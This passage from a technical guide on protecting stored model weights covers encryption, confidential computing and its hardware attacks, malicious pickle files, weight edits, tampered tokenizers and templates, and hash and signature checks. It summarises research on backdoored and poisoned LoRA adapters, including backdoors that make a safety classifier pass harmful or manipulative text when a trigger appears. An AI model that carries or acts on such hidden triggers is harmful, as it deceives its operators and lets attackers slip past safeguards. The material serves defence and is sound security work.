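3. When a model server starts, it downloads both and sends the encrypted data key to the key service.
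4. The service checks that the server may use the master key, logs the request and returns the plain data key.
5. The server decrypts the adapter in memory.

The log of key requests is especially useful for small files. A server needs the data key only when it loads the adapter, so a key request without a restart is suspicious, even if the 84 MB download went unnoticed. Some provider-side encryption reuses one data key for many files, so the log then has fewer entries than there were downloads.

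Encryption also lets the company act after a theft. If a thief has copied the encrypted adapter but not yet obtained its data key, the company can make the stolen copy useless by re-encrypting its own copy under a new master key and disabling the old one. Deleting a master key makes every file that depends on it unreadable, including forgotten backups. An intruder with permission to delete the key could destroy the model this way, so the company should use a key service that delays deletion and alerts someone during the wait.

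The table extends the five identities from the bucket to the key, for files that the company encrypts before upload.

| Identity | Request a new data key | Decrypt a data key | Change the key's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Yes | No | No |
| Approver | No | Yes | No |
| Server | No | Yes | No |
| Auditor | No | No | No |
| Bucket administrator | No | No | No |
| Key administrator | No | No | Yes |

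A training run that has to resume from its own checkpoints needs permission to decrypt them. Using a separate master key for checkpoints keeps that permission from extending to finished adapters. Different people should administer the stored files and the keys, because if one person does both jobs, a single stolen password gives an attacker access to both.

### Secrecy without integrity

RAND's storage guide recommends encrypting weights at rest and in transit "to ensure confidentiality and integrity". Encryption by itself provides only the confidentiality. Some methods combine each bit of the file with a bit of a secret stream that the key generates:

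c = m ⊕ s

Here m is the plain file, s is the secret stream, c is the encrypted file, and ⊕ gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. An attacker with write access but no key can flip bits of c, and the same bits of m will be flipped after decryption. An attacker who knows m, as anyone can when it is a public base model, can work out which bits to flip to turn it into another file of the same length.

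XTS, a common mode for disk encryption, gives an attacker less control over how the weights change. Changing one encrypted byte scrambles the 16-byte block containing it, which holds eight weights at two bytes each. The disk still returns the scrambled weights without an error.

Authenticated encryption detects such changes. AES-GCM, the usual choice, computes a 16-byte tag from the encrypted bytes and the key, and the software won't decrypt a file whose tag doesn't match. One AES-GCM operation can encrypt at most about 69 GB, so the software has to split a 112 GB checkpoint into pieces and check that none is missing or out of order.

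A matching tag shows that somebody with the data key encrypted those bytes, but it doesn't show when. An attacker with write access can put back an older version of the adapter, along with its own tag and encrypted data key, and it will decrypt correctly. To catch this, the server needs a trusted record of which version it should load.

### Formats that encrypt each array

Encrypting a whole safetensors file hides its header, so programs can no longer find and load individual arrays. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposed an extension of the format that leaves the header readable and encrypts each array with its own data key. The header holds the encrypted data keys and tags, a signature, and rules for releasing the master key. A key service can check the signature and the rules before releasing the master key.

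The researchers tested a prototype on six Qwen3 models. Encryption added about 0.25 KB per array, or 99 KB for the 8-billion-weight model. The speed of generating text hardly changed, but loading took much longer. These are their times in seconds for Transformers (Hugging Face's model library) and vLLM:

| Model | Transformers, plain | Transformers, encrypted | vLLM, plain | vLLM, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
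| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6 | 25.6 | 1.7 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.2 | 107.7 | 7.6 | 111.9 |

Zhu and colleagues report an average slowdown of about 8 times in vLLM, but their measured times give a range of 6 to 20 times. Most of the delay comes from the prototype copying data in memory. For one array of about 300 MB, decryption took 0.06 of the total 0.41 seconds, so better software could remove much of the delay.

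The loader treats a file without encryption fields as an ordinary safetensors file, so an attacker with write access could replace the encrypted model with a plain one and bypass every check. The header also specifies where the loader finds the key for verifying the signature. A server should refuse plain files where it expects encrypted ones, and should accept only signing keys that its owner has chosen in advance.

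The format also allows an owner to encrypt only some arrays, which the researchers say can give strong confidentiality with little overhead. They measured the time this saves but didn't test what a thief could do with the unencrypted arrays. If the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, a thief could replace the encrypted arrays with the public model's and might get a model that works nearly as well. If the private changes are in a separate adapter, the owner can encrypt all of them and leave the public base unencrypted.

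### Releasing keys only to approved software

Once a server has decrypted the adapter, whoever controls the machine can normally read the weights from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the memory of a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on the real one, with keys that the host's software never receives. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. NVIDIA has a matching mode for graphics processors (GPUs), which also encrypts the traffic between processor and GPU.

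Attestation is hardware-signed evidence of what software a machine is running, and a key service can demand it before releasing a key:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a measurement, which is a hash of the software it loads.
2. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The GPU produces its own signed report.
3. The virtual machine sends both reports with its request for the data key.
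4. The key service checks the signatures and compares the measurement with its list of approved software. It releases the data key only if everything matches.

Someone who controls the host can still start a modified model server that writes the weights to disk, but its measurement will differ, so the key service will not release the key.

The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, but not that the code is correct. If the approved version of vLLM has a flaw that leaks data, it would still pass attestation. The hardware also protects only memory, so files on disk still need envelope encryption.

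A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can also divert the connection to the attested machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The client verifies a genuine server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The team tried seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none stopped the attack. A key service that relied on the same protocol could send the data key to the wrong machine, so it should also require the server's ordinary credentials.

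### What confidential computing costs

Two groups measured the slowdown. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented one H100, a GPU from NVIDIA's previous generation, for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Asad and Grunseid (2026) used a machine with eight of the newer B200s for *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

| Hardware and work | Loss of throughput (tokens per second) |
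|---|---|
| One H100, Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| One B200, Qwen3-8B, standard server software | 34% to 39% |
| One B200, Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | Typically about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7, tuned software | About 3%, but 14% for short answers |
| Eight B200s, training | 10% to 13% |

On the H100, users also waited 21.8 per cent longer for the first token from Mistral and 27.8 per cent longer from Qwen. Wang and colleagues report throughput drops of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, but they divide by the slower, protected speed, so these figures show how much extra capacity a buyer would need to restore the original output.

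On the B200, the slowdown depended mainly on the server software. Asad and Grunseid found that the GPU's calculations ran at almost full speed, but the processor took about 12 microseconds longer to submit each piece of work to the GPU. In one vLLM test, about 185 submissions per step added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Software that records the whole step in advance and submits it once avoids most of this delay.

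Copying weights to a protected GPU is also slower. In one of their tests, it ran at 3.5 GB a second, compared with 51.6 GB a second without protection. At that speed, Llama 3.1 8B would still take under five seconds to copy, and the adapter about 0.02 seconds.

Both studies measured speed and did not test security. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, which is a reason to replicate their best results before relying on them. The H100 group had switched off Secure Boot, which checks software at startup, so a complete security setup might perform differently. An insurance company running an 8-billion-weight model on standard software should plan for the 34 to 39 per cent until its own tests show less.

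### Physical attacks on the hardware

Confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the company that owns the machine. In 2025 and 2026, researchers defeated that protection with small circuit boards, called interposers, placed between a server's processor and its memory.

WireTap and Battering RAM, both published in 2025, worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, published that October, extended the approach to DDR5, which current servers use. It relies on the same data at the same memory address always encrypting to the same bytes, which lets an attacker who watches the traffic gradually work out secrets, including the keys that sign attestation reports. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker with those keys can run AI workloads outside NVIDIA's protection.

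*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack on a protected machine's memory. An interposer board built with $159 of parts makes the memory ignore selected writes. The processor then reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly, and accepts it as current. Replacing an encrypted file with an older version exploits the same weakness. The attacker must already control the host's software and needs brief physical access to install the board.

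Researchers used the DDRop attack on Intel's TDX to read a protected machine's memory and make a malicious virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one. The attack has a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

Intel and AMD don't plan to stop such attacks. Intel's response to TEE.fail, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), confirms that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no planned mitigations. Both companies also called DDRop out of scope. A fix would require new memory-encryption hardware, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that waiting for it is unrealistic, partly because Intel discontinued an earlier design that resisted the 2025 attacks.

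AMD did repair Fabricked, a flaw that let a malicious host read protected memory and forge attestation reports using software alone. Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed it in April 2026. AMD's advisory lists firmware updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. A key service should therefore refuse to release keys to machines whose reports show outdated firmware.

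A guarded data centre makes the physical attacks harder, but De Meulemeester and colleagues list insiders, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as possible routes. An attacker can also forge attestation by installing the interposer in their own machine, so guards at the owner's data centre do not help if the key service accepts any genuine Intel processor. The service should release keys only to known machines whose software it has checked.

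### When encryption is worth its cost

A private adapter should almost always be encrypted with a separately controlled key. The claims adapter has 448 arrays, so the CryptoTensors format would add about 112 KB to its 84 MB. Loading it would take about a tenth of a second at the prototype's speed. Managing the keys is the larger burden, because losing the master key means retraining the adapter. A public base model needs only a hash check.

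For a private full-sized checkpoint, the choice depends on how often servers start. An extra 25 seconds to load an 8-billion-weight model hardly matters if servers restart once a month. The delay matters more for a service that starts servers whenever traffic rises, especially with a 32-billion-weight model, which took 104 seconds longer to load in vLLM. Provider-side encryption with a separate key avoids the slow loader, but the server's local copy then needs disk encryption.

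Training checkpoints call for the same choice, and the delay it adds to saving is worth accepting. Saving Qwen3-8B took 13.5 seconds longer with the CryptoTensors prototype. At that rate, a 112 GB checkpoint would take about a minute and a half longer to save, which adds up to about 25 minutes over a run that saves sixteen.

Confidential computing makes most sense for a valuable private model on rented machines, where the owner distrusts the host's software and administrators but trusts its physical security. The hospital that runs its adapter on its own server would gain little from it. A developer defending against state attackers at SL4 or SL5 can't rely on it alone, because such an attacker could plausibly reach the hardware.

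## What someone with write access can change, and what it does

Encrypting a private adapter with a separately controlled key stops many outsiders from replacing it with a file the server will accept. It doesn't stop a person or program allowed to encrypt and upload models, and it doesn't protect a public base model stored unencrypted. An attacker with that kind of write access can make the server run code, change what the model has learned, or edit the small files that tell software how to use the weights.

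| What the attacker alters | Write access needed | Effect | Sign it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pickle file | The checkpoint, or any other pickle file the program loads | The attacker's code runs on the machine that loads it | A changed hash; new processes or network connections at loading |
| Weights of a full model | The weight files | One fact or behaviour changes | A changed hash; often nothing in ordinary tests |
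| An adapter | The adapter file | A backdoor, or worse answers in general | A changed hash; sometimes a larger file or lower test scores |
| Training data | The examples, before training starts | A backdoor in a file that the owner then approves | A changed hash for the data, if the owner recorded one |
| Configuration, tokenizer or chat template | One small text file | Different instructions, settings or base model | A changed hash; a difference that a person can read |

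### Code that runs when a program loads the file

A pickle file is a program for a simple virtual machine built into Python. Most of its instructions create ordinary numbers, lists and text. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) sorts the dangerous instructions into those that import a function or class by name, those that call it with arguments stored in the file, and those that change an existing object. A legitimate checkpoint needs these instructions too, because PyTorch, the usual library for training models, rebuilds each array by calling one of its own functions. A malicious file uses them to call a function that runs operating system commands. Python's ordinary loader has no way to distinguish such calls from the ones the model's maker intended.

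The code runs with all the permissions of the program that opened the file. On the insurance company's server, it could read the decrypted adapter, the cloud credentials and the claims letters in customers' requests. Write access to one checkpoint can give an attacker read access to everything the server can reach. The file can still produce a working model after the code has run, so users may notice nothing. Blocking the server's outgoing connections makes it harder to send files out, but doesn't stop the code from deleting or changing them.

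Attackers already use this method. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face that collected details about the machine that loaded them, stole credentials or opened a connection for remote control. One study it cites found that the rate of malicious uploads had risen fivefold in a year. These findings show that people publish malicious models, but not that anyone broke into an honest publisher's storage and altered a model there.

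#### What safetensors removes

The safetensors format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so an attacker who edits the file can change the numbers in it but can't add a command that runs when the file is loaded. It is less flexible than pickle, which can store almost any Python object. The code that defines the model's layers has to come from somewhere else, normally an installed library.

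Sometimes that code comes from the model's own directory. A `config.json` can refer to Python files stored beside the weights, and Hugging Face's Transformers library will run them if the operator has enabled the `trust_remote_code` setting. An attacker who can write to the directory can then run code even if every weight file is in safetensors format. The insurance company doesn't need this setting for Llama, because Transformers already includes the code for it.

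*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists joblib, dill, ONNX, NumPy, HDF5 and TorchScript, along with pickle, among the ways of saving a model that can let an attacker inject code. The risk varies by format. Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attacks through ONNX, and NumPy needs pickle only for some kinds of array. A file's extension doesn't reliably show whether the file needs pickle. Qin and colleagues checked 1,266 files that had a suspicious extension but no valid scan result from Hugging Face, and found that 580 didn't need it.

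#### How much pickle is still in use

In the most recent count, Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle in 929 of them, or 9.3 per cent. Those repositories held 9,544 pickle-based model files, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month.

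Kellas and colleagues found pickle in 44.9 per cent of popular repositories of any age in March 2025. The later figure of 9 per cent covers only new repositories, so the difference between the two doesn't measure a decline. Together they suggest that publishers of new models mostly choose other formats while many older pickle files remain in use. In the 2025 study, repositories containing pickle had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month. Most of those downloads went to repositories that also offered safetensors, so the total doesn't show how often people loaded the pickle copy.

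A leftover pickle copy is a risk because some software will load it if someone with write access deletes the safetensors file. The operator can prevent this by deleting the pickle copy and setting the loader to accept only safetensors.

PyTorch has a restricted loader that allows only a short list of functions, and version 2.6 made it the default. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format. In 219 of them (15.4 per cent), at least one model needed a function that the loader blocks. Some libraries turn the restriction off so that such models will load. An operator who relies on PyTorch's default should check that their library leaves the restriction on.

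### Small changes to a full model's weights

The safetensors format does not protect against altered weights. An attacker can edit them to change one fact or behaviour without retraining the model, because the effect of a well-chosen edit depends on the input.

Researchers often treat the feed-forward part of a layer as a kind of memory. A matrix W receives a list of numbers k that represents a subject, such as a particular drug, and its output Wk makes certain words more likely. In simplified form, an edit that replaces this output with another, v, is

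W′ = W + (v − Wk) · kᵀ / (kᵀk)

where kᵀ is k written as a row. When the input is k, the new matrix gives exactly v. For any other input x, the output changes by

(v − Wk) · (kᵀx) / (kᵀk)

The number kᵀx measures how much x has in common with k. It is close to zero for most unrelated subjects, so the model's answers about them hardly change. Practical editing methods adjust the formula to better preserve the model's other facts.

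This correction has the same form as a LoRA adapter of rank 1. For one down matrix in Llama 3.1 8B, it can be specified with 18,432 numbers. Applying it slightly changes many of the matrix's 58,720,256 weights, which make up only 0.7 per cent of the model. The edited weights look like any others, but someone with a trusted copy of the base model can find the changed matrix by subtracting one model from the other.

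A narrow edit usually leaves ordinary test scores unchanged because the test is unlikely to include the altered subject. If an edit affects one input in 10,000, a random test of 1,000 questions has a 9.5 per cent chance of including an affected input. Even then, one wrong answer lowers the score by only 0.1 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

The fine-tuning survey by Li and colleagues describes BadEdit, a method that inserts a backdoor by editing a model's weights. It needs about 15 examples, and its developers reported high success on models from GPT-2-XL to Llama 2 13B, with little effect on normal performance. The backdoor also survived later fine-tuning. In their own experiments, Li and colleagues found that weight-editing attacks that work on earlier models are less effective on modern open ones. The older results therefore show that such attacks are possible,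 but not how often they would succeed on a current model.

#### Changes that appear only after the owner's next step

Some altered models behave normally until the user modifies them. Li and colleagues describe one attack in which the malicious behaviour appears when the user quantises the model, and another in which ordinary fine-tuning activates it. Testing the model as downloaded would miss both. The evidence for the fine-tuning attack comes from models with no more than three billion weights. That attack worked much less often when the user's training task conflicted with the hidden behaviour.

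An altered base model can also expose the data its owner later trains it on. In an attack called Privacy Backdoors, the attacker changes the base model so that membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the training data, works better after the victim trains it further. The attacker then needs only to query the finished model. The insurance company should therefore verify its copy of Llama before training, even though the copy isn't secret.

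Fine-tuning with an adapter usually won't remove a backdoor already in the base model. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) found that standard LoRA training is rarely strong enough to suppress the model's response to the trigger. The paper's modified training method reduced attack success substantially, but an owner who suspects tampering would do better to start from a verified copy.

### Backdoored adapters

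Most of the recent experimental evidence comes from adapters. Researchers report the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. That rate is of little use without the model's score on normal tasks, because people soon stop using an adapter that performs badly on them.

#### One backdoor added to many adapters

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRATK*, asked whether an attacker could train one backdoor and add it to many existing adapters without training each of them again. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on common-sense questions, short programming problems and medical exam questions. The hidden behaviours were answering harmful requests, insulting the user and refusing to help. These are the average results for the version of the attack that they recommend:

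| Model and task | Score with the clean adapter | Score with the backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, common sense | 87.5 | 84.7 | 95.8% |
| Llama, programming | 43.7 | 34.0 | 99.6% |
| Llama, medicine | 65.0 | 62.5 | 98.1% |
| Mistral, common sense | 86.2 | 85.7 | 72.6% |
| Mistral, programming | 34.3 | 26.3 | 99.4% |
| Mistral, medicine | 60.0 | 57.5 | 99.4% |

The table shows that the damage depends on the task. A loss of two or three points in medicine could pass unnoticed, but both programming adapters lost more than a fifth of their score, which a company that tests its adapters before release should catch. *JailbreakLoRA*, a later study of adapter attacks, also describes keeping good performance on several tasks as difficult for attackers. The table doesn't show which of the two models is easier to attack, because their triggers were arranged differently.

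Some results were also worse than the averages. On Llama, the common-sense score fell to 75.4 for adapters that changed only the query and key matrices. In another approach, the attacker continues training an existing adapter on malicious examples. This cut Llama's average common-sense score to 41.3 but left Mistral's at 85.5. An attacker can't be sure the damage will stay hidden without testing the particular combination of model, adapter and training method.

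File size can reveal some of these adapters, because the recommended attack adds matrices that the original adapter may not have had. At rank 16, an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B takes up 13.6 MB if it covers only the query and value matrices, and 84 MB if it covers all seven kinds of matrix. The claims adapter already covers all seven, so the attack would not change its size.

#### A backdoor made without the training data

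An attacker can backdoor a stored adapter without having the examples used to train it, as Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*. Their attack, CBA, uses only the adapter's weights, its configuration and a description of its task. They replaced the missing training data with between 330 and 1,520 synthetic examples per adapter.

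They tested six public adapters and gave full results for four. The false trigger rate in the table is the share of trigger-free inputs that still produced the malicious behaviour.

| Adapter and hidden behaviour | Task score before | Task score after | Attack success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier: calls harmful text safe | 0.931 | 0.954 | 82.4% | 6.8% |
| Chatbot: describes a politician negatively | 0.830 | 0.816 | 78.2% | 34.5% |
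| Privacy filter: leaves personal details visible | 0.957 | 0.963 | 76.6% | 18.2% |
| Medical assistant: recommends a brand of medicine | 0.649 | 0.643 | 67.1% | 33.8% |

Each adapter has its own scoring method, so the scores can't be compared between rows. Within each row the task score barely changed, and in two cases it rose slightly. A release test that used only this score would have passed all four.

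The false triggers are a weakness because users might well complain about them. The medical assistant recommended the brand on about a third of the test inputs that should not have set it off. Chen and colleagues call their attack stealthy because it reduced false triggers by 50 to 70 per cent compared with earlier methods, but those methods were very conspicuous. A more aggressive version succeeded on 86 to 96 per cent of triggered inputs and had false trigger rates of 23 to 75 per cent.

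The safety classifier is the most worrying of the four. The unaltered version already made the same mistake on 4.7 per cent of inputs without the trigger, so an increase to 6.8 per cent could look like normal variation. The attacker's text would pass the filter about four times in five.

#### How few training examples a backdoor needs

Lelle measured how much malicious training data a backdoor needs. The test used a rank-16 adapter on the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5, which decides whether a message is an attempt to manipulate an AI system. The backdoor was meant to make the adapter call such an attempt harmless whenever it cited a certain internet standard (an RFC). Lelle added poisoned examples to 546 clean ones and trained three adapters for each number of poisoned examples below, each with a different random seed.

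| Poisoned examples | Average attack success rate | Standard deviation | Average accuracy without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31% | 9 points | 94.5% |
| 20 | 73% | 17 points | 96.3% |
| 22 | 69% | 22 points | 96.8% |
| 23 | 92% | 2 points | 95.7% |
| 24 | 94% | 6 points | 95.7% |

An adapter trained only on clean data was 95.7 per cent accurate, so accuracy gave no warning. Near 20 examples, success depended heavily on which examples the random selection happened to pick. It became reliable at 23, which is 4.2 per cent of the number of clean examples. (The paper's summary gives that percentage for 25 examples.)

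The number of poisoned examples needed for a reliable attack varies with the model, the adapter's rank and the trigger phrase, so defenders can't base a rule on a fixed threshold. On the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5, the attack succeeded 58 per cent of the time with five poisoned examples and reliably with 15. On the smaller model, an adapter of rank 8 reached only 53 per cent with 25 examples. When Lelle used a different trigger phrase with 25 examples at rank 16, average success was 79 per cent.

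The trained backdoor also responded to phrases that weren't in its training data. With 50 poisoned examples, citations of other RFCs triggered it 96 per cent of the time, but similar citations of other technical standards did so only 17 per cent of the time. The model had apparently learned to react to the term "RFC" rather than to the form of a citation. On a small Llama model, the same training produced a backdoor that reacted to almost any opening phrase that began with "per". A defender who finds the attacker's original phrase therefore can't infer from it which other phrases will trigger the backdoor.

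These results come from a single-author preprint and a test set with only 60 manipulative messages. The repeated runs make the overall pattern more convincing than one strong result would, but the exact thresholds may not hold on other tasks.

#### Downloading an adapter and replacing a stored one

All three studies assume that the victim downloads an adapter from the attacker. None assumes that the attacker can write to the victim's storage, and none tested an attack against a company's release process.

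Write access would remove the attacker's hardest problem, which is persuading someone to choose the malicious adapter. The insurance company's servers already request the claims adapter, so if an attacker replaced it, they would immediately use the replacement on real letters. CBA fits this situation best because it starts from an existing adapter and produces one with the same matrices and dimensions. An attacker who can both read and write the bucket would have the weights and configuration that CBA needs.

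The attacker would still have to get past controls that don't apply to a public download. The permissions described earlier stop the trainer from overwriting an approved version, and the deployment specifies the exact version to load. A hash check would reject the replacement even if it performed well. The laboratory results show how dangerous a changed adapter can be once a server loads it, but they don't measure how often an attacker could get a server to load one.

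Adapters for image generators, like those for language models, can contain backdoors. *When LoRA Betrays* reports a 99.8 per cent success rate for an adapter that makes an image generator produce a picture chosen by the attacker when the prompt contains the trigger.

### Configuration, tokenizer and template files

Editing a small text file takes much less skill than editing weights. The attacker doesn't need a GPU or any training data, and the weight files keep their original hashes. But a person can easily see the change if they compare the file with an approved copy.

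#### The chat template

A chat template can contain conditions as well as fixed text, so an attacker could alter it to add a hidden instruction only when a conversation mentions a certain company. This would have the same effect as a backdoor in the weights. An attacker could also remove text that the owner depends on. In BackdoorAlign, a defence described by Li and colleagues, the provider trains the model to behave safely when a secret prefix of 150 random tokens comes before the user's message. If the template adds that prefix, deleting it removes the protection.

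Users can't see the finished input that the template produces, but the operator can log what the server sends to the model for a few fixed test messages and compare it with the expected text, character by character.

#### The tokenizer

If an attacker swaps the numbers that the tokenizer assigns to two words, the model treats each word as the other. This can be hard to notice because the same swapped table turns the model's answer back into text. If someone swapped "left" and "right" in the hospital's tokenizer, a summary that copied "left knee" from a letter would still say "left knee". The error would appear where the model used the word's meaning, for example in deciding whether two notes described the same side of the body.

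Tokenizer files can also hold rules that rewrite text before splitting it into tokens, for legitimate purposes such as making different space characters uniform. Someone with write access could add a rule that deletes or replaces a chosen word in every request, and the application's log would still show what the user typed.

#### Model and generation settings

Changes to `generation_config.json` mostly affect quality, for example by making answers more random or cutting them short. In `config.json`, a wrong number of layers usually causes an error or obvious nonsense. A wrong setting for token positions is harder to catch because it can damage answers about long documents while barely affecting answers to short test questions. Release tests should therefore include inputs as long as those the model will handle in use.

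The index file of a large checkpoint is also worth protecting, since it records which weight file holds each matrix. Someone who adds a new weight file and changes the index may be able to make the loader take one matrix from the new file, while the original weight files still match their recorded hashes. A check has to cover the index and reject files that don't belong in the directory.

#### An adapter that names a different base

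Some loading software fetches whichever base model the adapter's configuration names. An attacker who changes that name can make the software load a backdoored copy of Llama and apply the genuine adapter to it. Other software, including vLLM, uses the base model that the operator chose at startup, so the edit wouldn't change which base model the insurance company's server runs.

Swapping the base model under an adapter does not always produce obviously bad answers. In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, the first version of the LoRATK study, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied adapters trained for Llama 2 to Llama 2 Chat. A mathematics adapter raised the Chat model's score from 28.4 to 30.7 per cent, and a programming adapter lowered its score from 13.8 to 12.4 per cent. Satisfactory answers are therefore poor evidence that the server has loaded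 the right base.

The same experiment showed that an adapter's backdoor can work on a base model it wasn't made for. In the mathematics adapter, a backdoor that inserted a company's name into answers succeeded 92.5 per cent of the time on the original base and 60 per cent on the Chat model. In the programming adapter, its success rate fell from 85 to 15 per cent.

### Changes by insiders before approval

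An employee who prepares training data may be able to insert a backdoor without access to the finished adapter. The training job then produces the backdoored file, uploads it under its own identity and records the correct hash, and the company signs it like any other release.

Malicious training examples can be few enough to escape a casual review. In their 2024 study, Liu and colleagues used malicious examples equal to 1 or 2 per cent of the original training data, which would be roughly 200 to 400 for their programming adapter and 8 to 16 for their mathematics adapter. If the hospital has 10,000 discharge letters, nobody is likely to reread them all before each training run. The hospital can instead record a hash of the reviewed set, restrict who can add to it, and require a second person to check every later change.

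Having two people approve the finished adapter helps less here, because both may rely on the same accuracy test. One of them should check where the data and training code came from.

An insider may also want to make the model worse without adding a trigger. They could alter the optimizer's running averages in a training checkpoint and leave the weights untouched. The checkpoint would pass a test of the model's answers, but training would go wrong after it resumed. Engineers could easily mistake the result for a bad learning rate or a hardware fault. Restarting from an earlier, verified checkpoint with the same data and settings would help tell these causes apart.

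### Whether tampering is rare or rarely found

Confirmed cases of tampering with a stored production model are much harder to find than successful experiments. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face reported no evidence of changes to public models. The attacker who reached Cursor's cache altered a software extension. Fireworks AI reported an "impact" on unfinished models but did not say that anyone had changed them.

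Such attacks are probably uncommon. A criminal who can write to a server's files usually gains more, and sooner, by running code or stealing credentials. A backdoor in the weights is useful only to someone who can later get the trigger into the model's input and benefit from the result. The attack may also fail on the particular model. Besides the weak results for weight editing, Li and colleagues found that a backdoor meant to transfer from one language to another failed completely on models with one to four billion weights, although earlier work had reported near-perfect transfer in larger models.

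Poor detection would also explain a lack of reported tampering. Malicious code in a pickle file can leave processes and network connections that investigators can find, and Hugging Face scans uploads for such code, but a changed weight has no visible effect until the model receives an input that triggers it. A company that never recorded a file's hash can't easily show that the file has changed, and strange behaviour can have causes other than tampering. Li and colleagues found, for example, that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can weaken a model's refusal of dangerous requests.

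The absence of publicly known cases says little about how often models are altered. Suppose each altered model has the same independent chance of becoming public knowledge. If that chance were 1 in 2, the probability that five cases all stayed hidden would be only 3 per cent. If it were 1 in 100, about 300 cases could all stay hidden with a probability of 5 per cent. Nobody has measured the real chance, but for edited weights and backdoored adapters it is probably much closer to 1 in 100, because the usual tests miss them and companies have little reason to announce what they find.

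Deliberate changes to stored weights are probably still unusual, and the public record probably can't show how unusual. Evidence of malicious pickle files is much stronger, so an organisation with limited time should remove those first. Companies could improve estimates of how often weights are tampered with by comparing the hash of every model in use with the one recorded at release and publishing the number of mismatches, including those with innocent causes.

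## Verifying stored files with hashes and signatures

A backdoored adapter can pass every accuracy test a company runs, but its hash will differ from that of the file it replaced. A company that recorded the hash of each approved file can detect a change without knowing what the attacker did or which trigger activates the backdoor. The check is only as reliable as the recorded hash, and it protects only the servers that perform it.

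### From release to loading

When the insurance company approves a version of its claims adapter, its release program takes these steps:

1. It hashes every file in the directory, including the small ones. SHA-256, the usual hash function, produces 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key that nobody who can write to the bucket can use.
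4. It stores the manifest and signature in the registry with the version they describe.

Before loading the adapter, each model server continues:

5. It checks the signature on the manifest with a public key that the company installed on the server in advance.
6. It checks that the signer is allowed to approve this model.
7. It checks that the manifest describes the version named in the deployment.
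8. It hashes the files on its disk and compares them with the manifest. It refuses to load the adapter if a file has changed, is missing or isn't on the list.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its release. The insurance company's training job can sign the adapter when it finishes. The release program then checks that signature before adding its own, and the servers accept only the release program's signature.

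### An adapter with one changed value

Suppose the adapter has three files and a rank of 16, and someone changes α in the configuration from 32 to 64. The correction that the adapter makes to the base model doubles in strength, since α/r rises from 2 to 4. The configuration file stays the same length, so comparing file sizes would miss the change. Here is the server's comparison, with invented and shortened hashes:

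| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash on disk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `adapter_model.safetensors` | 7c1e…a904 | 7c1e…a904 | Match |
| `adapter_config.json` | 52b8…13fd | e09a…6c27 | Mismatch |
| `chat_template.jinja` | b3f0…48d1 | b3f0…48d1 | Match |

The signature is still valid because the attacker hasn't changed the manifest. The comparison for `adapter_config.json` fails, so the server rejects the whole adapter. If the company had signed only the weights, the altered adapter would have loaded.

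If the attacker can also write to the manifest, they can update the configuration's hash there, and all three files will match their listed hashes. A hash kept beside the file is therefore useful for detecting a damaged download but offers little protection against deliberate tampering.

| What the attacker replaces | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| The configuration | File hash |
| The configuration and its hash in the manifest | Signature |
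| The configuration, its hash and the signature, using the attacker's own key | Signer |
| Every file, with the manifest and signature of an older release | Version |

A hash also works without a signature if the company keeps it where the attacker can't change it, such as the repository that holds the deployment file. That may be enough for a company with one adapter and a few servers. Signatures save effort for a publisher with many users, who can check every later release with the same public key instead of getting a new hash through a trusted channel each time.

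### The OpenSSF Model Signing specification

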